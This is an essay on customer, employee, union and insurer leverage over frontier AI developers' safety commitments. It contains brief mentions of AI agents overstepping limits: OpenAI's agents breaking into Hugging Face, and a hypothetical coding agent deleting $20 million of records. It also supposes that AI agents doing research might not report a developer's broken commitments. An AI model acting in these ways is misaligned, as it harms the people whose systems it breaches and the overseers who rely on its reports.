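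Customers who demand safety need a safer alternative to switch to, not just a cheap one. A clothing brand that left a dangerous factory could send its orders to one that had passed inspection. But suppose a bank threatens to leave Anthropic unless the company lets outside evaluators in. If OpenAI and Google have also refused outside evaluators, the bank can carry out its threat only by moving to a developer that is no better, or to an open-weight model that its developer cannot take back if it turns out to be dangerous. The bank might leave anyway in protest, but its shareholders would reasonably ask what it had gained. Customers' power over safety therefore depends on at least one good developer accepting their terms first. The hope of winning their business gives a developer a reason to do so.

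### What customers have put in their contracts

Businesses' contracts today suggest that they have not used much of this power. Dinneen and Vagle write that developers usually keep the right to change the terms on their own and can easily reset them when they release a new model. This is nearly the reverse of the Accord, under which the stronger party could not drop its promises when they became inconvenient.

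Even on privacy, which customers care about a great deal, developers' promises are loosely worded. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train models on business customers' content without permission. OpenAI defines that content as what customers put in and what comes out, and does not specify what it means to "develop or improve" its services. Dinneen and Vagle think this could let a developer use summaries of how a customer works, or build tests from its data. Customers have almost no way to catch a developer that breaks the promise, because only the developer knows what it trained on. Dinneen and Vagle suggest that contracts should list what a developer may do with data and forbid everything else. The same drafting would help with safety commitments. An arbitrator could enforce a list of tests with dates and a named evaluator more easily than a promise to "test models responsibly",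 which could mean almost anything.

Vendors of business software, including AI developers, normally cap what they will pay a customer when something goes wrong, often at about a year's fees. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a coding agent, which then deletes records worth $20 million. Under such a cap, the developer pays at most $1 million and the customer bears at least $19 million, so the developer has less reason to spend money on preventing the accident. A stranger who is harmed hasn't signed that contract and may be able to sue the developer for the whole loss. But if the stranger sues the customer, as Air Canada's passenger did, the customer may be unable to recover more than the capped amount from the developer. A higher cap is therefore one of the simplest safety demands a customer can make. It requires no inspector, because the developer would have more of its own money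 at risk and would decide for itself which precautions were worth buying.

Banks have good reason to ask for more than the standard terms, since their regulators hold them responsible for failures at their suppliers, and many are large enough to negotiate. It is hard to find out what they have obtained because such agreements are usually confidential. Dinneen and Vagle point out that this secrecy favours developers, which know who has obtained strong protections while their other customers do not. Developers have been willing to improve a customer's data protection once the customer learned what others had obtained. Dinneen and Vagle therefore want the law to let companies share their negotiated terms without fear of an antitrust case, much as a 1984 American law let semiconductor firms cooperate on research. That would also make joint bargaining easier. But the concessions they describe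 protect the customers' own data.

### The campaign against ChatGPT

Consumers have organised over the military use of AI, an issue separate from their own data or bills. On 27 February 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT.

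The next day, 295% more Americans removed the ChatGPT app from their phones than the day before, compared with a usual daily change of about 9%, according to figures from the research company Sensor Tower in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday. Claude's rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude became the most popular iPhone app and that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store increased by 775% on Saturday.

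These changes cover only a few days, and large percentages can represent small numbers of people. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so one day with nearly four times the usual number of removals may not have affected it much. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal Raises Military AI Ethics* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's log of AI incidents, reports that over 1.5 million people joined the campaign. But joining an online campaign can mean just signing a form, and many of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. OpenAI's revenue was still growing in the third quarter, though it might have been higher without the campaign.

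OpenAI did respond within days. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company should not have rushed the announcement. He promised to amend the contract so that the military would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of American citizens. This may not have been much of a concession, since the original agreement already contained limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Nor can anyone separate the effect of departing users from that of critical press coverage or unhappy staff. But OpenAI conceded more in a few days than Facebook did during the month-long boycott against it.

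The bargaining model from the previous section suggests why consumers might be more useful here than their spending implies. A free ChatGPT user cannot get a discount by threatening to leave and can move to Claude in a few minutes, so even a mild dislike of surveillance may be enough to make them go. Losing one such user costs OpenAI very little, so the campaign needs either enormous numbers or a way to worry the company's business customers, investors and staff. The campaign also rewarded Anthropic for keeping a limit that had just lost it a government contract, and a developer that expects such rewards may find the next expensive promise easier to make.

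### Paying for the safety of others

Business customers are more likely to complain about price than about safety. In Axios' report on the spending backlash against Anthropic, customers complain about their bills and disappointing savings. The report describes one company that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. A finance director with that problem would care more about getting a discount than about testing the model for dangerous biological knowledge. Lawyers worry about confidential data and engineers about breakdowns, and all of them can reasonably say that preventing terrorism is someone else's job.

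Customers may even bargain against safety. By August 2026 Anthropic would not provide Fable 5, then its leading public model, to organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer does not store their conversations. Dinneen and Vagle treat this as a sign of Anthropic's growing power over its customers. Anthropic says it needs the stored data for safety work and does not train models on it. Stored conversations can help a developer spot people who misuse its models, so Anthropic's reason is at least plausible. A group of banks strong enough to block the change would have protected their own secrets and perhaps made criminals harder to catch.

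But clothing brands at first had little interest in the lives of their suppliers' workers. They signed the Accord because campaigners had made the deaths of garment workers a threat to their sales. A similar campaign over AI could start with a few supermarkets, airlines and high-street banks that use the models, rather than with the developers. It would ask these companies to buy only from developers that accept an outside evaluator, and to sign a contract that someone else could enforce. The companies would have a reason to agree even if they did not care about the victims, because their reputations would be at risk.

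Croucher and colleagues warn that the Accord may be difficult to copy, because clothing companies depend unusually heavily on their reputation with consumers. This is a serious problem for AI, since many of the biggest business spenders are venture-backed firms with no famous name to protect. Consumers also usually can't tell which model wrote a company's software, whereas they can read the label in a shirt. The Accord followed a disaster that killed more than a thousand people, and the Fair Food Program took nine years of campaigning. If customers wait for an AI disaster before they organise, they will be too late to protect the people it harms, who may include the customers themselves if the disaster is very large.

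Some customers would suffer from the same attacks as everybody else. A bank that fears criminals with stolen AI models has its own reasons to want developers to secure their weights. It would probably value this more than a law firm would, and might pay slightly more for it. But it would still prefer another bank to do the bargaining. Industry associations could solve this problem by negotiating for all their members, if competition law allowed it.

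None of this would help much in holding a developer to a promise to halt development, because a halt leaves customers waiting for better models. If only one developer stopped, its customers' competitors could buy a stronger model from another developer, so even a customer that had secured the promise would have good reason to hope the developer never had to keep it.

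## The case for employees and unions

A developer that loses a customer loses some income, but one that loses a leading researcher to a competitor falls behind while the competitor moves ahead, because the researcher knows which methods work and which waste months. Researchers are so scarce that one who quits can usually find a similar job easily.

This could give a small group a lot of leverage. Suppose a developer takes in $5 billion a month, slightly less than Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, and fifty of its researchers threaten to leave unless it lets external evaluators examine its unreleased models. If losing them would delay the next model enough to cost 5% of one month's income, the developer would lose $250 million, or $5 million per researcher. Even if it thought the chance of their leaving was only 50%, it would expect to lose $125 million by refusing. That is probably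 much more than hosting the evaluators would cost, though far less than the cost of a six-month halt to development.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based in London. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, an article from a publisher sympathetic to organised labour, Steinhorn (2026) reports that the company worries about losing staff and has not laid anyone off in years.

Employees can also see things that customers have to take on trust, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised, how much time the testers had and what the published report left out. They have more reason than most business partners to care about harm to third parties. A large enough disaster would harm them and their families too, and some took the job because they feared one. But, like customers, they could use their bargaining power to get more money instead of safety, and they may have no safer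 developer to move to.

### Unions and deaths in coal mines

Unions have more experience with physical danger than with software. The United Mine Workers of America, the main union of American coal miners, has safety committees at individual mines. The committees do their own inspections and accompany federal inspectors. In extreme cases they can shut down a dangerous section, a power the union won in its contract with the mine operators.

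For a long time, there was little evidence that this worked. Studies of mines in the 1970s and 1980s found no fewer injuries where there was a union, and sometimes found more. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, suspected that unreliable injury reports were partly responsible. Deaths are hard to hide, but a miner without a union might hide a sore back for fear of losing his job, which would make his mine look safer than it was.

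She therefore looked at different types of injury separately. Her data covered 2,635 underground mines between 1993 and 2010, 355 of which had a union for at least part of that time. She compared injuries per hour worked, adjusting for the mines' size, age, productivity, location, past injuries and past penalties, among other things. Union mines reported about 35% more of the injuries that are easiest to hide or dispute, such as those from repeated strain. But they had about 65% fewer deaths and nearly a quarter fewer traumatic injuries, which include fractures, burns and amputations.

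These figures are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 14 to 32% for traumatic injuries and 29 to 83% for deaths. Only 353 miners died in the sample, 75 of them in union mines. In the largest quarter of mines, unionization was associated with 30% fewer traumatic injuries, but in the smaller half Morantz found no reliable difference. She suggests that unions in small mines may struggle to keep up an active safety committee. There was also little difference in traumatic injuries before 1999, so unions may have become effective at preventing them only recently.

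The study can't prove that unions caused the difference. Morantz had no data on the age, experience or pay of the miners at each mine, any of which might affect accidents. Following mines as they gained or lost a union would have helped, but only about 6% did, and around half of those went through another upheaval at about the same time. Most earlier researchers thought that dangerous mines were more likely to unionise, in which case the real benefit would be larger than her estimate. But her estimate could be too high if operators who neglect safety are good at keeping unions out. She also notes that most studies of other industries have found no clear effect of unions on accidents.

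Still, it is hard to explain by reporting alone why union mines recorded more minor injuries but fewer deaths. The pattern suggests that a union at an AI developer might protect people who report problems and give somebody other than management the power to stop dangerous work. However, the miners were protecting themselves from explosions and falling rock, whereas an AI researcher is in no more danger than anyone else if a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital.

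### Google and Project Maven

The best-known success of technology workers came in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and publicly pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

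Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), less than seven years after making it. Google had written the pledge itself and could delete it without asking anyone. The staff who won it had no contract to enforce, unlike the unions in Bangladesh, which could take a clothing brand to arbitration.

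In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and Google went ahead anyway. Current and former employees told Nolan that they had lost leverage since 2018 because of layoffs, cost-cutting and heavy spending on AI. Other possible reasons are that the protest was smaller than in 2018 and that Google probably had more to lose by refusing, now that military work had become an important market for AI. Staff who objected also had fewer employers to move to, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms and, among the leading developers, only Anthropic had refused.

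### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff used much more power in November 2023, against the nonprofit board that then controlled the company. The board's legal duty was to its mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. Altman returned within the week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

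No customer has ever made a threat like this to a frontier developer. The staff could have taken almost everything of value with them, and the board had every reason to believe they would go, because Microsoft's offer meant they would lose little by leaving. The staff also organised in a weekend, while clothing brands and farmworkers needed campaigns to bring enough people together.

But the employees demanded the return of a chief executive, and this removed directors who had the legal power to restrain him. They may not have been voting against safety. The board explained itself badly and did not point to a specific danger, so many employees probably thought they were saving the company from a reckless decision. They also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale would have been worth much less, or nothing,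 if the company had collapsed.

The revolt shows how quickly researchers can act together when another employer promises to take them all. Staff could more easily win a safety commitment if a competitor offered jobs to anyone who left over safety. The competitor would have a selfish reason to do this, because it would gain researchers. Whether the public benefited would depend on how careful the competitor was.

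### The right to warn

Many employees who worry about safety would be content with permission to talk about it. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the promise. The following month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

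"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter, argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have financial reasons to keep it quiet and have few obligations to share it. Ordinary whistleblower protections mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that the letter raised broke no law. The letter asked developers for four promises: to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks; to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation; to support a culture of open criticism; and not to punish staff who go public after other methods have failed.

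These were mostly versions of the least demanding safety commitment, protection for staff who speak out. Such protection can improve safety only indirectly, by helping outsiders learn that a developer has broken a more important promise. This may be why developers sometimes resist it, even though it requires so little of them.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Google's removal of its weapons pledge started a longer campaign in London. Staff began to organise in February 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. In spring 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) asked its members at DeepMind whether to seek union recognition, which means the employer accepts a union as the bargaining body for a group of staff. The union said that 98% were in favour, but only existing members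 could vote, and the reports do not give their number.

In early May the staff wrote to management asking it to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite. Nolan reports that they gave Google ten working days to agree or to accept mediated talks. They wanted the company to restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse to work on projects they thought immoral. They also wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries. The CWU said the wider campaign would include "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on important products such as the Gemini assistant.

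On 20 May, Google declined to recognise the unions "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", its spokesperson said (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026), but it agreed to talks through a public mediation body. The talks went badly, and John Chadfield, a CWU officer, complained that management had left them to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says that it acted in good faith throughout and listened both to employees who wanted a union and to those who did not.

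On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes in Britain. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would bind Google. Bot Mutiny puts the number of staff who would be covered at about 1,000, all in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. The unions need more votes for than against, and the organisers hope that over half of the office will take part. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that the vote would happen soon, but gave no date.

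A new legal right to enter workplaces has made it easier for unions to reach staff. After unions gained this right, Google agreed in November to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

Winning the ballot may not give the staff a say over military contracts. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's lawyers think a union could negotiate only over holiday, pay and hours, not over which projects people work on. The staff want their agreement to include the right to refuse certain projects.

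Google has a strong argument if the committee imposes recognition, because the British law on compulsory recognition limits collective bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless the employer and the union agree to include other things. When an employer recognises a union voluntarily, a broader definition applies, which also covers how duties are divided among workers. That comes close to a right to refuse a project, although it would be hard to extend it to choosing the company's customers. By turning down voluntary recognition, Google has therefore moved the dispute to the narrower definition, which suits it better.

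Strikes raise a similar difficulty, because British law protects a union that organises one only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or duties. A strike against a military contract itself might expose the union to a lawsuit. A strike over whether engineers must work on weapons would probably be safer, because it concerns their duties.

A recognised union could still get some of what it wants by trading. It might demand a large pay rise, then offer to accept less in return for the right to refuse military work. Members would have to give up some pay, and those who joined mainly for better pay might object. A union that can force its employer to discuss pay but not ethics will be under some pressure to use its leverage on pay.

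Even if the campaign won all its demands, it would not cover most of the commitments that frontier developers could make. The staff are asking for limits on use and an ethics body, but not for secure model weights or conditions under which Google would halt development. A right to refuse work also does little to limit the company if someone else is willing to do it. Google could easily reassign a task that one engineer out of a hundred refused, but it would struggle if the only five people who understand a system all refused.

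### A lifelong ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, was part of the union campaign and objected to Google's military contracts for more than a year. She worked on reducing the electricity grid's carbon emissions, which she came to call "building the nice face of the devil" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). When she asked to discuss one of the contracts at a team meeting, a senior manager refused. She resigned on 20 October 2026 and made public a clause in her employment contract that barred her from disparaging the company for life.

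Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier developer with such a strict clause. Her complaint was about weapons, but other employees pointed out that the clause could also stop people from warning the public about dangerous AI, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports. In early November a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving.

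Google has also changed the contracts of new employees, but older contracts were still in dispute when Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Steinhorn reports that the company is now considering amending those too. Amended contracts would be more reliable than the executive's assurance. A researcher deciding whether to speak out has to consider what Google might do in ten years, under different managers, and Google's weapons pledge lasted less than ten years.

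Liguori and a few colleagues got further with this in about two weeks than 600 employees had with a letter about the Pentagon, probably because Google had less to lose by agreeing. It gives up almost nothing by letting former employees complain, and suing a young mother for criticising the use of AI in war would have been terrible publicity. Cancelling the military contract would have lost it money and the government's goodwill.

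### The resignations and letters of 2026

The largest staff letter on AI safety appeared in July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow AI development deliberately. More than 1,300 people eventually signed.

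The letter's signatories appealed to the government and asked nothing of their employers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist. Their signatures made the letter more persuasive to politicians, but it was useless as a threat to the companies because their own leaders were asking someone else to act. The signatories had a good reason to approach the government. They thought that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone, and staff at a single developer cannot change that.

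Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to get there first. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

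Coxon's resignation made AI risk a national subject. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached over 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Within days, the heads of several developers were also calling for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Coxon had this influence because he knew the companies from the inside and his colleagues confirmed what he said. An outside critic with the same opinions would have had a much smaller audience.

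There is less evidence that the developers gave anything up in response. Nolan writes that, partly because of the July letter, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins. Huamani mentions only a pause in some evaluations. Either way, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

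Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right because most of the evidence is inside OpenAI.

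In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's safety committees that their own dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny leaking to the press. They say that OpenAI had encouraged staff to consult independent safety organisations before the dismissals, and that employees no longer know what the rules are. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the external evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. If people in such jobs fear that an ordinary conversation could get them dismissed, external evaluators will learn less, even with formal access.

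David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, also resigned that autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson had been there for three and a half years and counted himself among its longest-serving employees. This is largely because OpenAI has hired rapidly, but it means few people there can remember what the company promised in 2022.

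People who resign over safety also leave the company to colleagues who worry less about it. Coxon's departure was effective because it surprised people. A tenth such resignation might get little attention, and by then Anthropic would have lost ten of the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision.

### Shares in the company

Technology companies pay their staff partly in shares, so an employee who demands an expensive safety commitment is asking for something that would reduce their own wealth. Steinhorn cites high pay and stock options as one reason unions are rare in the industry. Only 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% elsewhere. Employees' shares in frontier developers can be worth a great deal. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Nolan reported that its valuation could approach $2 trillion and that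 OpenAI was hoping for more than $1 trillion.

An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $5,000 if a commitment lowered the company's value by 0.1%, and she might happily accept that to be a little safer. If a six-month halt lowered the value by 20%, she would lose $1 million. She might still support the halt if she agreed with Hubinger about the danger, but many of her colleagues would look for reasons to think he was wrong. Shares are therefore a serious obstacle to a halt but a minor one to external evaluators or better protection for staff who speak out.

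Wealth can also make people more independent. An engineer who has sold $3 million of her shares can afford to resign, and the listing of Anthropic's shares should eventually make them easier to sell. Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, wrote that employees worry more about AI the more senior they are. Senior people usually own the most shares, so if he is right, owning shares does not stop people from worrying, though it may still stop them from doing much about it.

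### Disagreement among staff

In November 2026, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to halt all training of new models, while others were confident that people would always be able to control them. This account comes from an Axios report based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources, summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026). Employees this divided could not credibly threaten to quit unless development stopped, because those who disagreed would stay and continue the work.

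Unhappy employees also don't all want the same thing. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that Liguori left over current military work rather than fears of an AI apocalypse. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American researchers care more about human extinction than about contracts with defence departments. The London campaign may therefore be hard to copy in California, although some Anthropic staff are reportedly interested in organising, partly because they worry about who controls the company.

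These groups could still cooperate on promises that help them both. An engineer who opposes autonomous weapons and one who fears a rogue model would each benefit from the right to criticise their employer, an independent body that hears complaints, and evaluators who can publish what they find. Similarly, OpenAI's staff did not need to agree about AI to call for Altman's return in 2023.

### When AI does the research

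Liguori thinks that developers could not withstand a strike, because models such as Gemini and ChatGPT need constant human maintenance. That may soon change as developers hand more of their research to their own models. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable too.

Automation might give some employees more leverage at first. If a project needs a hundred researchers and agents learn to do 90% of the work, each of the ten people who do the rest could hold up the whole project by leaving. But keeping ten people happy with money would cost much less than keeping a hundred happy, and the other ninety would have no leverage left. Once agents can do the last tenth of the work, the developer can continue the project through a strike.

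Fewer people would also know when a developer broke a commitment. A developer can more easily skip promised tests quietly when three people know about it than when three hundred do, and AI agents working for it may not report the breach.

Nobody knows how soon this will happen, but *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include the people running the research, says it could be close. Employees who want a lasting commitment therefore have reason to seek one soon, in a form that someone else can enforce, such as a contract that gives an external evaluator the right to sue. Google's staff relied on their own power to protect the weapons pledge, and by 2025 that power was no longer enough.

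## How insurers have made dangerous industries safer, and where they have failed

An insurer that covers a company's liability has to pay when the company harms a stranger, so unlike most of the company's customers, it has a financial reason to prevent such harm. Insurers have used their power over clients to make textile mills, electrical goods and probably nuclear power stations safer. They have achieved little in computer security in more than twenty years.

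### How an insurer can change what a company does

An insurer can refuse to cover a chemical plant against explosions, or agree only if the owner installs certain safeguards. A refusal matters most where the law requires insurance or a bank will not lend without it.

An insurer can charge less for a plant it judges safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, defend insurers as private regulators partly for this reason. In a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, they compare such a price to a tax on danger. A government rule usually requires the same safeguard from everyone, whereas an owner whose premium depends on safety can decide whether the safeguard is worth its cost at her plant.

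To set such prices, an insurer must find out how safe each client is. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a client built its landfill and how it handles waste. These visits can also teach clients how much difference their precautions make, which they often don't know.

The insurer can also make the policyholder pay part of any loss, usually through a deductible, a fixed sum she pays before the insurer pays anything. After an accident, the insurer investigates and may refuse to pay if she lied on her application or ignored a condition of the policy.

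Insurers can also change a whole industry. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the results, and they lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. Hundreds of millions of drivers could hardly have organised this themselves. The same problem arises with anti-theft transmitters. They deter thieves from stealing other people's cars too, so a driver who buys one pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, and too few drivers buy them. An insurer that covers many cars gets more of the benefit, and Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often take 20% off the premium of a driver who installs a transmitter.

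### Moral hazard

Insurance also makes people less careful, because they have less incentive to prevent a loss that someone else will bear. This weaker incentive is called moral hazard. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an explosion that would cost its owner $50 million, an expected loss of $500,000 a year. Better valves would cost $200,000 a year and reduce the chance to 0.4%. If she has no insurance, she will buy them, because they cut her expected loss by $300,000 a year. If an insurer bears the whole loss and charges the same premium either way, she will save $200,000 a year by not buying them.

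The insurer can solve this by taking $300,000 off the premium if she fits the valves, provided it can check that they work and knows how much safer they make the plant. A deductible would give her much less reason to fit them. If she had to pay the first $5 million of any loss, the valves would save her only $30,000 a year. They would be worth buying only if she had to pay more than $33 million, two-thirds of the loss.

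Even a perfectly priced discount for taking precautions only makes a policyholder as careful as she was before she bought insurance. This is the main doubt that the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz raised in 2022. They think that insurers' precautions mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself creates, and that a deductible is simply less insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue, however, that insurers often know more about danger than their clients or the government do, and so can make clients safer than they would have been without insurance.

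In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to settle when each side is right. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, though he reports many failures. He defines the net regulatory effect as the reduction in harm after accounting for moral hazard. He argues that an insurer can have this effect only if something was already making the company it insures careless, such as overconfidence or fear that competitors will overtake it while it tests its products.

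A company might also be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a company worth $100 million runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that would cost strangers $1 billion, and could remove the risk for $4 million a year. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so the precaution is worth taking. But the company can lose at most $100 million, which makes its own expected loss only $1 million a year, so it will not spend the $4 million.

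An insurer that covered the full $1 billion would have to charge at least $10 million a year if the company did not take the precaution, and could charge far less if it did, so the insured company would take it. But the law has to require this insurance, because companies would not buy it voluntarily when most of the premium would go towards claims they could never have paid themselves.

There is some evidence that insurance can make dangerous industries safer. Trout cites work by the economist Judson Boomhower suggesting that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes in oil and gas drilling, and studies in which insurance seems to have reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. For small, frequent pollution, the benefit was weak at best, and insurance sometimes made matters worse. Car insurance can also do harm. Trout cites a study of traffic deaths that found strong evidence of moral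 hazard among drivers.

### Factory fires and electrical goods

Fire insurers were among the first to reward safety. Benjamin Franklin helped found one in Philadelphia in 1752. Like the later factory insurers, it was a mutual, owned by the people it insured. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) credits Franklin's approach with encouraging safer building.

Zachariah Allen, a mill owner in Rhode Island, made his textile mill safer from fire and asked his insurer for a lower premium, but the insurer charged safe and dangerous mills the same rate. In 1835 he and other mill owners set up their own insurance company, the first of the factory mutuals. It inspected members' mills and returned any premiums it didn't need for claims. Later in the century the factory mutuals promoted automatic sprinklers.

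Some of the mutuals' success must have come from choosing careful owners, since a company that insures only safe mills will have few fires even if nobody changes anything. But owners who wanted the lower price had to meet the mutual's standards, and sprinklers put out fires whether or not the owner is careful.

Trout says that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals, which are owned by the companies they insure. The members keep whatever they save by preventing accidents, so safety research pays for itself more easily. They also understand each other's business, and each has a reason to complain about a careless member, because they would all have to pay for that member's accidents.

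Electricity became a new cause of fire in the late nineteenth century, and insurers had little idea which equipment was safe. William Henry Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, persuaded insurers to pay for a laboratory. Underwriters Laboratories opened in 1894. It wrote standards, tested products against them and let manufacturers label those that passed. Insurers could then ask whether the lamps in a building had the label instead of examining each one.

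This worked partly because one test could cover thousands of identical lamps. The insurers also shared the laboratory, so none lost business by paying for research that its competitors could use for free. Insurers went on to develop many of the fire codes that builders, firefighters and lawmakers later adopted.

Pooling information helped in medicine too. Trout and colleagues credit the Closed Claims Project, which collected records of old malpractice claims, with producing better methods that helped reduce deaths sharply. Insurance also became easier to get.

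### Nuclear power

American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s because an accident could have bankrupted them, and private insurers would provide only $60 million of cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 in response. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress that the Act was meant to ensure that there was money for victims and to stop the fear of enormous claims from keeping companies out of the industry. The government promised $500 million on top of the private insurance, and the Act limited total liability to the combined $560 million.

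The industry has since replaced the government's money for large reactors with its own. Each site now has $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the total available is $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS 2025), and a possible 5% surcharge on the contributions would raise it to about $16.3 billion. An operator with ten reactors could owe almost $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a strong reason to care how its competitors run theirs.

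American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies that share the risk, provides the $500 million. It employs nuclear engineers and radiation safety specialists, who inspect the plants and recommend improvements. Their findings determine each plant's engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's inspection body. ANI can apparently tell safer plants from less safe ones, which an insurer must do for its prices to encourage care.

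Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while the leading government study of the time had estimated one in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of the actual record found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

It is hard to say how much safer ANI has made the plants, because the NRC and the industry's own inspectors visit them too. *Engineering for Safety*, ANI's description of its engineers' work, presents their inspections as a supplement to those by the NRC and the industry. If all three usually agree about which plants are safe, ANI may not be adding much.

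The Act also limits the incentive to be careful, since neither insurers nor operators have to pay for damage beyond the roughly $16 billion that the industry covers. When insurers would not provide enough cover in the 1950s, Congress shielded the companies from part of their liability instead of making them wait until they could prove their plants were safe. A government that badly wants another technology may do the same.

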